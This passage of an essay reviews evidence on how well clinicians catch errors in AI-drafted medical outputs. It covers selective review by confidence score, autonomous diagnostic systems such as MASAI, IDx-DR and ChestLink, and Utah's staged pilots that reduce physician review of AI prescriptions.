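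A catch rate of one third is close to the 35% that doubled the break-even cost in the earlier calculation. But it is an average over four particular mistakes, and the doctors knew no real patient was waiting for the reply. They were also asked to work from the drafts, which clinicians often decline to do in practice. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) examined the records of 75 health professionals in New York and found that they used only 19.4% of the AI drafts they received. Clinicians who ignore most drafts will pass on fewer of the errors in them, whatever their catch rate.

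*Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) sets out the protocol for a randomized trial in Pakistan that tested AI advice instead of drafts. The researchers recruited 44 physicians who had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its answers critically. Each physician diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. Half saw the original recommendations, and the others saw recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

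*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that blinded reviewers scored physicians' reasoning at 84.9% when the physicians received sound advice and 73.3% when they received faulty advice. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. Physicians given faulty advice also chose the right leading diagnosis less often, in 76.1% of cases compared with 90.5%.

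The trial does not show how often participants caught the planted errors, because a poor score can have causes other than accepting an error. The averages also include the three cases in which both groups saw sound advice. If both groups did equally well on those, the gap on the faulty cases was about 28 points. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that around 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who read the bad advice may have been even larger. Participants had no patient to examine and had 75 minutes for all six cases.

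Other experiments are more encouraging. *The Impact of AI Assistance on Radiology Reporting* (2024) used GPT-4 to simulate draft reports, with one to three errors planted in half of them. Radiologists took 435 seconds on average with the drafts and 573 without them, and the final reports showed no significant difference in serious errors. But only three radiologists took part, so the experiment could easily have missed a real increase in such errors.

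Reviewers do much better when their only task is to find mistakes in a text. *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow* describes a test in which Gertz and colleagues added omissions, insertions, spelling mistakes and left-right confusions to 200 radiology reports. Senior radiologists caught 89.3% of the errors, and less senior doctors caught 80.0%. A reader can often spot such an error from the report alone, as when the findings mention the left knee and the conclusion the right, but recognising that a child's vomiting points to diabetes takes a fresh diagnosis. A hospital that uses the 89.3% figure to justify its message review would therefore be relying on results from a much easier task.

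### Why reviewers miss errors

Biro and colleagues suggested several reasons for the misses in their experiment but did not test them separately. According to Medical Economics, these include burnout, a tendency to assume that the AI's answer matches one's own, and failing to see other diagnoses when the AI's answer seems plausible. The last two are close to what psychologists call anchoring, in which an initial answer biases later judgments towards it. A doctor who reads a draft about stomach viruses already has a plausible diagnosis in mind, and may look for signs that fit it instead of asking what else could be wrong. Accepting the draft is also easier than correcting it, since sending it takes one click.

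Anchoring probably matters more when an output is hard to check. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, notes that people defer to a system more as its output becomes harder to verify independently. It also cites evidence that junior and non-specialist staff accept wrong outputs more often, which is a problem for any hospital that wants to save money by assigning review to its lowest-paid doctors.

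Rare errors are also hard for reviewers to catch. During the Northwestern study, a system that read the AI drafts screened 97,651 X-rays for unexpected collapsed lungs that needed urgent attention. It missed nine of the 33 cases, or about one in every 10,850 X-rays. A radiologist who reviewed 100 drafts a day would see such a miss only about twice a year. *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013) measured the effect of rarity on breast screening. Radiologists missed about 30% of cancers when the researchers mixed the test cases into the normal workload, where cancer is rare, but 12% when half the cases had cancer.

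Smaller mistakes are more common than this, at least in written notes. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* cites an evaluation by Asgari and colleagues of 12,999 sentences from clinical notes written by language models. They found invented material in 1.47% of the sentences and judged 44% of those inventions serious enough to affect care. At that rate, a 20-sentence note has about a one in four chance of containing at least one invention, if errors occur independently. The reviewer still reads dozens of sound sentences for every false one. Omissions were more frequent, at 3.45%, and may be harder to notice because there is no wrong sentence to question.

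Time pressure makes each of these problems worse. *Large Language Model–Assisted Radiology Report Quality Assurance* estimates that senior radiologists in China's large tertiary hospitals review more than 100 reports a day. Over eight hours, that leaves less than five minutes for each report even if they do nothing else. Correcting poor drafts can take up some of that time. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes a large study in which errors and unnecessary details in drafted replies gave physicians more to edit.

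Many people also worry that language models are persuasive because they write fluently. Readers can take bad writing as a sign that its author was careless, but a model's mistakes tend to be as well written as the rest of its output. This worry is plausible, though *Augmentation or erosion?* found no study that had tested it directly. Dratsch and colleagues misled radiologists with only a rating, so automation bias does not require fluent text.

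Doctors who work with AI may, over time, lose some of the skill they need to check it. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced software to point out growths in the bowel. In examinations done without the software, doctors found a precancerous growth 28.4% of the time before it was introduced and 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so other changes at the centres may explain part of the fall. If the effect is real, a catch rate measured in a system's first month could overstate the rate a few years later.

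### Green's case against mandatory review

Ben Green, who studies technology and public policy at the University of Michigan, argues that requiring human review can itself do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examines 41 policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms. He concludes that people mostly can't do what these policies expect, because they follow bad advice, override good advice and struggle to tell the two apart. The policies still help agencies justify flawed algorithms, since officials can present the reviewer as a safeguard. The reviewer is also easy to blame when the algorithm fails.

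This could leave people worse off. Suppose a hospital would run a system without review only if no more than 1% of its outputs contained a serious error, but it accepts one with a 3% error rate because doctors will check every output. If the doctors catch a third of the errors, as in Biro's experiment, 2% of patients still receive a seriously wrong output, which is twice the rate the hospital would have tolerated without review.

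Green would require an agency to show, before using an algorithm, that the algorithm suits the decision and that the proposed form of oversight works in practice. The public could then review the agency's case and reject it. If people can't oversee the algorithm effectively and it isn't good enough to run alone, the agency shouldn't use it.

One reply is that the reviewer's institution can be redesigned. In *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Johann Laux assumes that overseers may lack competence or have bad incentives. He proposes safeguards such as requiring overseers to justify their decisions, having several people decide together and limiting how long they serve. These could help a committee that oversees a welfare algorithm, but they would be much harder to apply to a doctor answering dozens of messages between appointments.

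Green's evidence may also apply less well to medicine than to criminal justice, because a radiologist can compare the draft with the image, while a judge can't look up whether a defendant will commit another crime. Still, the physicians in Biro's study had the patient's message in front of them and missed most of the errors. Access to the evidence helps only if reviewers use it, and a fluent draft makes it easier for them to skip that step.

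Defenders of review can also point out that doctors make mistakes without AI. *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation* describes a large study of chest X-rays in which raters accepted 70.5% of AI preliminary reports and 73.3% of radiologists' reports. If a draft is nearly as good as a doctor's own report, even mediocre review might produce a better result than the draft or the doctor alone. At Northwestern, the screening system flagged a large collapsed lung that a preliminary human reading had missed, but nobody saw the alert because the system was running silently as a test. The hospital had already discharged the patient and called them back six hours later, after a senior radiologist had reread the X-ray.

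This is a good argument for AI-drafted reports, but it doesn't refute Green, because it is mostly about the quality of the drafts, not the review. His demand for evidence seems reasonable, and researchers can meet part of it before a system reaches patients. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) tested a voice-based diagnostic assistant in deliberately difficult simulated consultations to measure overreliance as well as any gain in accuracy. A hospital that makes a doctor's signature its main safeguard could reasonably ask for such a test first.

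### Testing the remedies

To reduce anchoring, reviewers can record their own judgment before they see the AI's. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato et al., 2022) tested this with 19 veterinary radiologists reading animal X-rays. Those who gave a provisional answer first were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion. People may become attached to their own first answer. The method also takes away much of the time saved by a draft, so it probably suits a few high-risk findings better than whole reports. For instance, a radiologist might record "no fracture" before opening the AI's draft and leave the rest to the model.

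The evidence for highlighting uncertainty is better, at least in simulations. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomized trial of 72 AI-trained physicians. Two of the researchers, Sheikh and Alizai, also worked on the Pakistani trial. All the physicians could consult ChatGPT-5.1 on six cases, three of which had planted errors. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on benchmark tests, along with a numerical rating and a traffic light for each case. Their reasoning scores were 7.6 percentage points higher than the other group's (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

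The researchers tested these cues together, so it is hard to say which one helped. The traffic light seems more likely to have helped. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* cites research in which clinicians reading chest X-rays followed wrong advice even after learning that the system was unreliable. Unlike a general warning, a red light on one case shows a doctor which of 50 drafts to distrust.

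The traffic light came from the average rating of three other language models. This method may have worked unusually well in the trial, because people had planted the errors and the other models did not share them. In ordinary use, models trained on similar material may make the same mistake and give it a green light. Doctors might then check the output less carefully than they would have with no light.

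False findings in a report can also mislead an AI checker. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) tested four AI models from one company on medical images they had already interpreted correctly. When the researchers added a false finding and attributed it to a radiologist, the models changed their answers in 77% to 89% of cases. When they attributed the same finding to a software tool, the weakest model was misled just as often, but the strongest was misled in only 7.7% of cases. Telling the models to verify findings against the image seemed to help, but the results were not statistically conclusive. The rates are very uncertain because each model had only 13 to 18 usable cases. Still, a hospital that wants a second model to check reports would do well to have it read the image before it sees the text.

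Explanations are a popular remedy with weaker support. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* finds that they don't consistently reduce automation bias and can increase trust in wrong recommendations. A language model can produce a convincing rationale for almost any diagnosis, so the doctor may anchor on the rationale too. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* argues that the format of explanations may matter and that earlier research largely neglected it. The source links proposed in *Evidence-Linked Radiology Reporting* look more promising in principle, because a doctor can compare a sentence with a measurement without trusting the model's reasoning. However, the proposal is a design, and a trial would be needed to show that it raises catch rates.

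Another approach is to keep planting errors after the experiment ends. Airports similarly insert images of fake weapons into scans of real luggage, then tell screeners whether they caught them. A hospital could put a known error into one draft in every 100 and remove it before the report reaches a patient's record. At 100 drafts a day, a radiologist would see 50 planted errors in 50 working days. If she caught two thirds of them, the hospital would know her catch rate to within about 13 percentage points. A serious drawback is that the hospital would have to make sure no planted error stayed in a real patient's report.

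Planted errors are clearly useful for measuring review, but there is less evidence that they improve it. *Low Target Prevalence Is a Stubborn Source of Errors in Visual Search Tasks* (Wolfe et al., 2007) found that, in laboratory searches, short bursts of practice with frequent targets and full feedback helped people find rare targets afterwards. Most of the other methods tested did not. Reviewing a few faulty drafts at the start of a shift might help doctors in the same way, and would keep the planted errors away from real patients. It is uncertain whether the effect would carry over from simple images to medical prose.

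Workload limits address time pressure directly. *The Effect of Faster Reporting Speed for Imaging Studies on the Number of Misses and Interpretation Errors* (Sokolovskaya et al., 2015) compared how five radiologists read CT scans at their normal pace and at about twice that speed. Major misses rose from 10% of scans to 27%. The sample was small and involved no AI, but the result suggests that there is a limit to how fast a doctor can check drafts properly. Workload limits are also easy to enforce, because systems like Northwestern's already record how long each report takes. Their main drawback is that slower checking reduces the time the drafts save. Northwestern's radiologists saved 29 seconds per X-ray, so an extra half-minute of checking would cancel the saving.

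## Sending only the doubtful cases to a person

A reviewer who reads every output spends most of the day on correct ones. Selective review sends a person only the outputs most likely to be wrong, which can catch nearly as many errors with much less work. It requires a score that separates doubtful outputs from sound ones, and someone to occasionally check the outputs released without review.

### From score to release

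The system produces an output and a score that estimates how likely the output is to be wrong. Outputs that score above a threshold go to a person, who approves or corrects them, and the rest take effect at once. Some outputs never get a score, for instance because a photograph is blurred or the software fails. The safest default is to send those to a person too.

Image software usually produces a number for each possible diagnosis, which can serve as the confidence score. *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* (Kim, Chang and colleagues, 2026) describes two other methods. Developers can run one model several times with random parts switched off, or train several models, and treat disagreement between the answers as a sign of doubt. They can also ask a language model how confident it is.

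*Coverage* is the share of outputs that the system releases without review, and *selective risk* is the error rate among those outputs. Releasing more usually raises the selective risk. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) showed in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* that this trade-off can be steep. To guarantee an error rate of 2% or less, with 99.9% probability, in software that labels everyday photographs, they had to limit it to about 60% of the images.

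The company in the earlier break-even calculation had 100,000 outputs, 2,000 of them wrong, and paid $4 for each review. Its reviewers caught 70% of errors. Suppose the company now uses a score to sort those outputs into three groups.

| Chance of error | Outputs | Errors | Cost of reviewing the group | Errors stopped | Cost per error stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 80,000 | 200 | $320,000 | 140 | $2,286 |
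| 4% | 15,000 | 600 | $60,000 | 420 | $143 |
| 24% | 5,000 | 1,200 | $20,000 | 840 | $24 |

If the company reviews only the two riskier groups, it spends $80,000 and stops 1,260 errors. That is 90% of what full review would stop, at a fifth of the cost. Coverage is 80% and selective risk is 0.25%.

Selective risk leaves out the errors that reviewers miss. Here 200 wrong outputs go out unreviewed, but another 540 go out after a reviewer approves them. The company might therefore gain more from improving its reviews than from lowering the threshold.

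### Where to set the threshold

The break-even formula used the average error rate, but it also works for a single output if p is the chance that this output is wrong and L the loss it would cause. Reviewing the output then saves p × d × L on average, where d is still the catch rate. That is worth the cost of the review, c, when

p × d × L > c, or p > c / (d × L)

If a review costs $4, reviewers catch 70% of errors, and each missed error costs $1,000, an output is worth reviewing when its chance of being wrong is above 4 / (0.70 × 1,000), or about 0.6%. A person would therefore review an output with a 1% chance of being wrong, but not one with a 0.2% chance.

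The threshold depends heavily on how much an error costs. If an error costs $50, review pays only when the chance of error is above about 11%. If it costs $20,000, review pays above 0.03%, which in practice means reading nearly everything. A company whose system both answers questions and moves money therefore needs a separate threshold for each kind of output. If it has too few reviewers to read everything above the thresholds, it can rank outputs by expected saving and have reviewers read the highest-ranked first.

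### When the score is badly calibrated

The formula works only if p is calibrated, meaning that outputs given a 1% chance of error are wrong 1% of the time. Suppose 10,000 outputs each have a score of 0.5%, but 5% of them are wrong. The rule releases them all because 0.5% is below the threshold. Reviewing them would cost $40,000 and catch 350 of the 500 errors, preventing $350,000 in losses.

Language models' stated confidence has been a poor basis for such a rule. Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*, found that models tended to be overconfident and mostly gave figures between 80% and 100%, often in multiples of five. That scale is too coarse for a threshold of 0.6%, because an answer with 95% confidence goes to a person, an answer with 100% confidence goes straight out, and few answers fall in between.

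Omar and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking the Confidence of Large Language Models in Answering Clinical Questions*, tested 12 models. Qwen2-7B, one of the weaker ones, was right 46% of the time with an average confidence of 76%. GPT-4o was right 74% of the time with an average confidence of 63%. Its underconfidence would waste reviewers' time but do little other harm. The more serious problem was that GPT-4o's confidence was only 5.4 percentage points higher on right answers than on wrong ones, and no other model had a wider gap. A confidence threshold would therefore do little to separate right answers from wrong ones.

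Newer models have replaced most of those in these two studies and may well do better. A company can check its system by having people grade outputs and comparing the error rate with the score, although confirming a rate as low as 0.6% takes thousands of graded outputs. If the score ranks outputs correctly but doesn't match the error rate, the company can replace each score with the error rate measured for outputs with that score. If right and wrong outputs get much the same scores, adjusting the scores won't help.

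Calibration can also change when a developer updates the software. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compares two versions of a commercial model that scores mammograms from 1 to 10. The older version gave the top score to 87.1% of the cancers that screening had detected, and the newer version gave it to 93.5%. Installing the update would have changed which women got extra scrutiny at a clinic that kept its threshold at 10.

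### Learning to defer

Cases that are hard for software are often hard for people too. Kim and colleagues point out that the images a model is uncertain about tend to be ones that expert graders disagree about. If so, the catch rate among referred cases may be lower than average, and sending them to a person achieves less than the formula suggests.

*Learning to defer* addresses this by also estimating when the person would be wrong. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2018) set out the approach in *Predict Responsibly*. Developers train the routing rule on past cases for which they have the AI's output, a person's decision and the right answer. If h is the chance of a wrong result after a person has handled the case, the case goes to a person when

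(p − h) × L > c

Suppose an output has a 10% chance of containing an error that would cost $1,000. If a reviewer would lower that chance to 3%, review saves $70 on average, well above its $4 cost. If the reviewer would get this kind of case wrong 11% of the time, review slightly raises the chance of error, and the system should release the output even though it is doubtful. When both the system and the reviewer are likely to be wrong, the case probably needs something else, such as another test or a more senior doctor.

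The simpler threshold assumes that reviewers never make a correct output wrong. If they do this to 1% of correct outputs, and each such mistake also costs $1,000, the threshold rises from 0.6% to about 2%.

Dvijotham and colleagues (2023) applied the idea to medical images in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral to clinicians*. On past mammograms from a UK screening programme, their rule for choosing between the AI and the clinicians cut false alarms by 25% without missing more cancers, and cut clinicians' workload by 66%. But the researchers used decisions that clinicians had already made. A radiologist who receives only hard cases, along with the AI's opinion, may read them differently.

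### Breast screening in Sweden

The strongest clinical evidence comes from a randomized trial called MASAI. European breast-screening programmes normally have two radiologists read every mammogram. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports on 105,934 women randomly assigned to either this standard or a system that used AI to decide which mammograms needed a second reading.

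In the AI group, software scored each examination from 1 to 10. One radiologist read each examination scored 1 to 9, and two read each one scored 10. The radiologists could see the score from the start, but they were supposed to read the image before turning on the software's marks around suspicious areas. Reading in that order guards somewhat against anchoring. The software failed to score 368 examinations. Under the protocol, examinations it did not process went to standard double reading.

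The developer had calibrated the software to give each score to about a tenth of examinations, but only 7.2% got a 10. The AI group needed 61,248 readings and the control group 109,692, a reduction of 44.2% after adjusting for group size. Radiologists found 338 cancers in the AI group and 262 in the control group, with almost the same number of false alarms.

The number of women who develop cancer between a clear result and their next screening is a better test of a screening method's safety than the number of cancers it finds, because some of the extra cancers found might never have caused harm. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.55 of these interval cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the control group. The researchers had decided in advance to accept a rate up to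 20% higher with AI. The confidence interval ran from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the AI group narrowly met that standard. Screening detected 80.5% of cancers in the AI group and 73.8% in the control group, and specificity was 98.5% in both.

This is good evidence that a programme like Sweden's can drop most second readings, but much weaker evidence that it can drop the first, because a radiologist still read every examination. The radiologists also rejected many of the software's warnings. They were told to recall every woman in roughly the top 1% of scores unless the finding was obviously a false alarm, and they recalled only 38.9% of these women.

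In the trial, the software both sorted the examinations and marked suspicious areas, so it is hard to say how much each contributed to the gain. The scores may also have helped by making radiologists more alert where cancer was more likely. Hernström and colleagues showed radiologists the scores partly for this reason, which is a sensible response to the finding that people miss rare targets.

### Results that no doctor reads

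The eye-screening system IDx-DR, now called LumineticsCore (*Determinants for scalable adoption of autonomous AI*), replaces the doctor's first reading, so no doctor looks at the images of patients who test negative. Abràmoff and colleagues (2018), in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, tested it on 900 people with diabetes in primary-care clinics and compared its results with those of an expert reading centre. It detected 87.2% of patients with more than mild disease and correctly cleared 90.7% of the others. It could not get a usable image in about 4% of cases.

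The selective risk of such a system depends on how common the disease is. In the trial, 23.8% of participants had it. Out of 1,000 similar patients with usable images, the system would clear about 722, of whom 30 would have the disease, a selective risk of about 4%. In a clinic where 10% of patients had the disease, the same detection rates would give about 13 missed cases among 829 cleared, or 1.6%. A clinic therefore can't use a trial's selective risk without adjusting it for its own patients.

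Those figures cover only one disease. The FDA's *De Novo Summary (DEN180001)* warns that the system does not look for any others, so a patient with glaucoma can get a correct negative result and go home untreated. An eye specialist looking at the same image might have noticed the glaucoma.

The manufacturer reports that more than 1,000 clinics use the system. According to *Artificial intelligence in retinal care*, the manufacturer also accepts contractual liability for the results, which is unusual. This seems a good arrangement because it gives the company that designed the system a financial reason to care about missed cases.

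Oxipit's ChestLink reports a chest X-ray on its own only when it finds nothing abnormal, and leaves every other X-ray to a radiologist. Diagnostic Imaging's *Autonomous AI Shows Nearly 27 Percent Higher Sensitivity than Radiology Reports* describes a study in which Andersen and colleagues ran ChestLink on 1,529 past X-rays from four hospitals. ChestLink flagged 1,090 of the 1,100 abnormal ones, a sensitivity of 99.1%.

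ChestLink would have released 130 X-rays, of which 120 were normal and 10 were not. Only one of the 10 misses was critical, a faint sign of pneumonia. Coverage was therefore 8.5% of all X-rays, and selective risk was 7.7% of those released. Selective risk was this high despite 99.1% sensitivity because 72% of the X-rays in the study were abnormal. If only 10% were abnormal, the same software would release about a quarter of all X-rays, and about one in 280 of those released would be abnormal.

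Radiologists' original reports identified only 72.3% of the abnormal X-rays. Andersen and colleagues caution against concluding that the software outperformed the radiologists. Most of the radiologists' misses were unremarkable findings that these hospitals don't routinely report, and the developer had tuned ChestLink to avoid misses while accepting many false alarms. The hospitals also had not put the software into use, so the study could not show what happens to patients whose X-rays nobody reads.

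#### Small polyps in the bowel

Researchers in Montreal have compared AI working alone with AI assisting a doctor. During a colonoscopy, doctors usually remove small polyps and send them to a laboratory. If software could identify the polyps on screen, a clinic could discard them and save the cost of testing them. Djinbachian and colleagues (2024), in *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence vs Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Human Optical Diagnosis of Colorectal Polyps*, randomly assigned 467 patients to be diagnosed either by the software alone or by a doctor who had seen the software's diagnosis. They checked both groups' diagnoses against the laboratory's findings.

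The software alone was right about 77.2% of polyps and the assisted doctors about 72.1%, so the software was at least not worse. It was better at scheduling the patient's next colonoscopy, agreeing with the laboratory-based schedule in 91.5% of cases, compared with 82.1% for the doctors. Adding a person seems to have made the result worse in this case.

Rex, in *Autonomous CADx Program Outperformed Experienced Endoscopists in Assigning Postpolypectomy Surveillance Intervals*, attributes the software's better results to its never labeling a polyp as a sessile serrated lesion, a type that calls for an earlier return visit. The doctors could use that label, but no one can reliably identify this type by eye in such small polyps, so the doctors made mistakes that the software could not. His explanation is convincing, and it leaves little evidence that the doctors' judgment was worse in general.

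In the same trial, the software's high-confidence diagnoses were 77.2% accurate, the same as its diagnoses overall. Either nearly all its diagnoses were high-confidence, or high confidence did not indicate which ones were right. A clinic could not have used the software's confidence to choose which polyps to send to the laboratory.

The doctors' accuracy was also a fairly low standard to match. MDedge's *Autonomous AI Outperforms Humans in Optical Diagnosis of Colorectal Polyps* reports that the software had a negative predictive value of 63.0%, meaning that 37% of the polyps it classed as non-adenomas were actually adenomas, the kind that can turn into cancer. The assisted doctors were wrong about 29% of the polyps they classed as non-adenomas. Zivic, Jakovljevic and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Computational Models in the Detection of Colorectal Carcinoma*, conclude that there is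 still not enough evidence for clinics to remove polyps and discard them without a laboratory test.

### The dispute over autonomous X-ray reading

Radiologists' organisations have opposed autonomous reading for years. In 2020 the American College of Radiology and the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) asked the FDA to hold off on creating a path to approval for it. As Ridley reports in *ACR, RSNA call on FDA to hold off on autonomous AI*, their letter covered software that only identifies normal examinations, which is what ChestLink does. They argued that algorithms often perform poorly when scanners and patients differ from those in development, and that there was no clear way to ensure that performance held up over time. A doctor can also consider the patient's history and notice secondary findings.

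These objections are reasonable, although radiologists have a financial interest in the outcome. Cancer scores changed between two versions of the same mammography software, which shows why performance needs checking over time. The societies wanted hospitals to document safety during supervised use before removing the doctor.

RSNA's *AI and Chest X-Rays* describes a debate at the organization's 2025 meeting in which Saurabh Jha of the University of Pennsylvania argued that doctors no longer use chest X-rays to make diagnoses, so reading one no longer requires a medical degree. Warren Gefter, also from Penn, replied that current models are not accurate or comprehensive enough to work alone. In an informal poll, 68.4% of respondents sided with Gefter. Jha's premise is questionable, at least for the patient in the ChestLink study whose X-ray showed a faint sign of pneumonia.

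According to ReachMD's *Clinical Validation Of Generative AI For Chest Radiograph Reporting* (2026), seven thoracic radiologists judged reports written by AI and by radiologists on X-rays from 1,539 people. They found 88.4% of the AI's reports acceptable, compared with 89.2% of those written by radiologists. The AI's reports identified 81.2% of the abnormalities that needed follow-up, compared with 59.4% for the radiologists' reports, but raised more false alarms.

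"Acceptable" included reports that needed minor revision. When the judges counted only reports that needed no revision, the AI's share fell to 66.8% and the radiologists' to 75.7%. The stricter standard is more relevant to autonomous use, since nobody would revise the reports. Most of the radiologists surveyed did not consider the AI's reports reliable enough to replace their own.

Neither percentage shows whether selective review would work. If a score could pick out the two thirds of AI reports that needed no changes, a hospital might safely release some of them without review and send the rest to a radiologist. If it could not, a third of the released reports would need revision, and nobody would know which ones.

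The quality of AI-written reports also depends on the model. Eun Kyoung Hong, a radiologist at Stanford, compared four models that write reports and found that the share of reports judged acceptable ranged from 28% to 67%, and the share with invented content from 5% to 55%. She told RSNA that AI can help draft reports but is not ready to sign them.

For now, the case for releasing clearly normal X-rays is stronger than the case for letting a model write every report. A developer can set a very cautious threshold for normal X-rays, and the software has only one statement to get right. The hospital would still have to check some of the X-rays it released. Otherwise, the societies' complaint about monitoring would fully apply.

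### Errors among the released cases

Reviewers in a selective system see only the cases the rule sends them, so they regularly see false alarms but never the errors that the system released. A falling number of corrections might mean that the system has improved, or that its mistakes have started to score well enough to skip review.

Liu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mobile AI-Assisted Oral Lesion Triage for Community Oral Cancer Screening*, show that reviewing only the referred cases can hide what the software missed. In eastern Taiwan, trained non-specialist staff photographed the mouths of 602 people, and software flagged 68 lesions as high-risk. Specialists confirmed 12 of them. If the specialists had stopped there, the software would have appeared to miss nothing. But they also reviewed all the other usable images and found four more high-risk lesions, so the software had missed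 a quarter of the total. The specialists could see the software's results, so they may have overlooked others.

Those four misses were among 3,932 lesions that the software had not flagged as high-risk, a selective risk of only 0.1%. Selective risk can therefore be very low even when the software misses a large share of the dangerous cases. A random check of 5% of the unflagged lesions would most likely have found none of the four.

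Some errors come to light later without any sampling. Breast-screening programmes can link their results to a cancer registry and count the interval cancers, as MASAI did, but they have to wait about two years. The count also includes both missed cancers and ones that nobody could have seen. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025), radiologists re-examined the earlier mammograms of 119 women with interval cancers and found visible signs of cancer in only 37, even in hindsight. Most organisations have nothing like a cancer registry to check their results against.

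An organisation can also use a score to look for mistakes among cases that have already been cleared. A Swedish trial, *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening*, did this with women whose mammograms radiologists had cleared. It randomly assigned those with AI scores in the top 6.9% to be offered an MRI scan or not. This method finds missed cancers much more efficiently than scanning women at random if the score is high when radiologists miss a cancer. It can't find cancers in mammograms that radiologists cleared and the software scored low.

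Of these methods, only random checks of released cases can find errors of every kind soon after they happen. They also help with retraining, because a model retrained only on the cases that reviewers corrected gets no examples of the errors that were released with a good score, so it will probably keep making them.

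## Reducing review in stages, as in Utah's prescription pilots

Random checks of released outputs can also be the last stage of a longer plan. An organisation starts with a person approving every output, counts how often that person disagrees with the system, and reduces the checks if disagreements are rare. The plan needs a starting grade of oversight, a measured test, a rule for moving to a lighter grade, and a rule for moving back if results get worse.

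The US state of Utah is letting companies reduce physicians' review of AI prescriptions in stages. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can suspend some state rules for a company that wants to test an AI service, in return for safeguards and regular reports. Since January 2026, Doctronic has used AI to renew prescriptions under such an agreement. Legion Health has a similar agreement for psychiatric medicines, and Nolla Health has one for an app that can write a patient's first prescription for acne. In all three pilots, physicians first approve every prescription, then review every one after the AI has issued it, and finally review only a sample.

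### One renewal, from login to pharmacy

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* sets out each step of a renewal. The parties signed it in October 2025, although it is still titled a draft. Suppose a woman in rural Utah is running out of lisinopril, a blood-pressure medicine on Doctronic's list. Before the software discusses her request, Doctronic must tell her that she is dealing with AI, how it will use her data and how to complain to the state.

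She creates a free account and proves her identity through an outside verification company. Next she photographs the pill bottle or an old label, and the software matches the name to hers and reads the drug and dose. If it can't do this, it gives her an email address for technical support. She can ask for a physician at any point, but the software doesn't send her to one when the photograph fails.

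Doctronic then queries Surescripts, a US network that holds prescription records. If the network has a newer prescription with a different dose, a clinician licensed in Utah takes over. Otherwise the software questions her much as a doctor would. It confirms what she takes and why, and asks whether the medicine works, whether she has side effects or allergies, what else she takes, and whether she has been ill or missed a blood test. If she says she is pregnant, the case should go to a physician, because lisinopril can harm a fetus.

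If the software finds the renewal appropriate, it prepares a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. It is not allowed to start a new medicine or change a dose. In the first stage, a physician has to approve the prescription before it goes to the pharmacy. In later stages, it goes there directly.

The prescription's label shows that it came from an AI system, and the pharmacist can refer it to a Doctronic physician. Once physicians stop approving renewals in advance, the pharmacist will be the only professional who handles each one before the patient takes the medicine. The pharmacist can catch an unusual dose or a drug interaction, but is much less likely to notice a problem if the patient forgot to mention a symptom, because the prescription will look normal.

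### How the three companies move from stage to stage

A gate is a test a company must pass before physician review is reduced. Doctronic's gates are listed in its agreement, and Legion's are in a summary by the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy. For Nolla, the pass marks come from *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026), by the law firm Holland & Knight, and the patient numbers come from HealthDay (2026).

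| | Doctronic | Legion Health | Nolla Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the AI may do | Renew about 190 common medicines | Renew certain psychiatric medicines | Prescribe and renew eight acne creams and gels |
| Physicians approve each case first | First 250 patients | First 250 requests | First 100 patients, with two physicians |
| Physicians review every case afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Next 1,000 requests | Next 400 patients, weekly |
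| Physicians review a sample | 5–10% of renewals each month | Random sample each month | At least 10% each month |
| Agreement needed to move on | No figure set | Over 98%, then over 99% | At least 95%, with no missed hard stops |

A hard stop is a fact about the patient that requires sending the case to a physician. Legion's hard stops include pregnancy, suicidal thoughts and signs of mania.

Published accounts of Doctronic's first stage differ. *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, by the law firm Dinsmore, describes it as the first 250 renewals in each drug class. Part 3C of Doctronic's proposal, which is part of the signed agreement, and the proposal's workflow description both define it as the first 250 patients. The listed medicines fall into at least nine classes, so Dinsmore's version would require at least 2,250 reviews.

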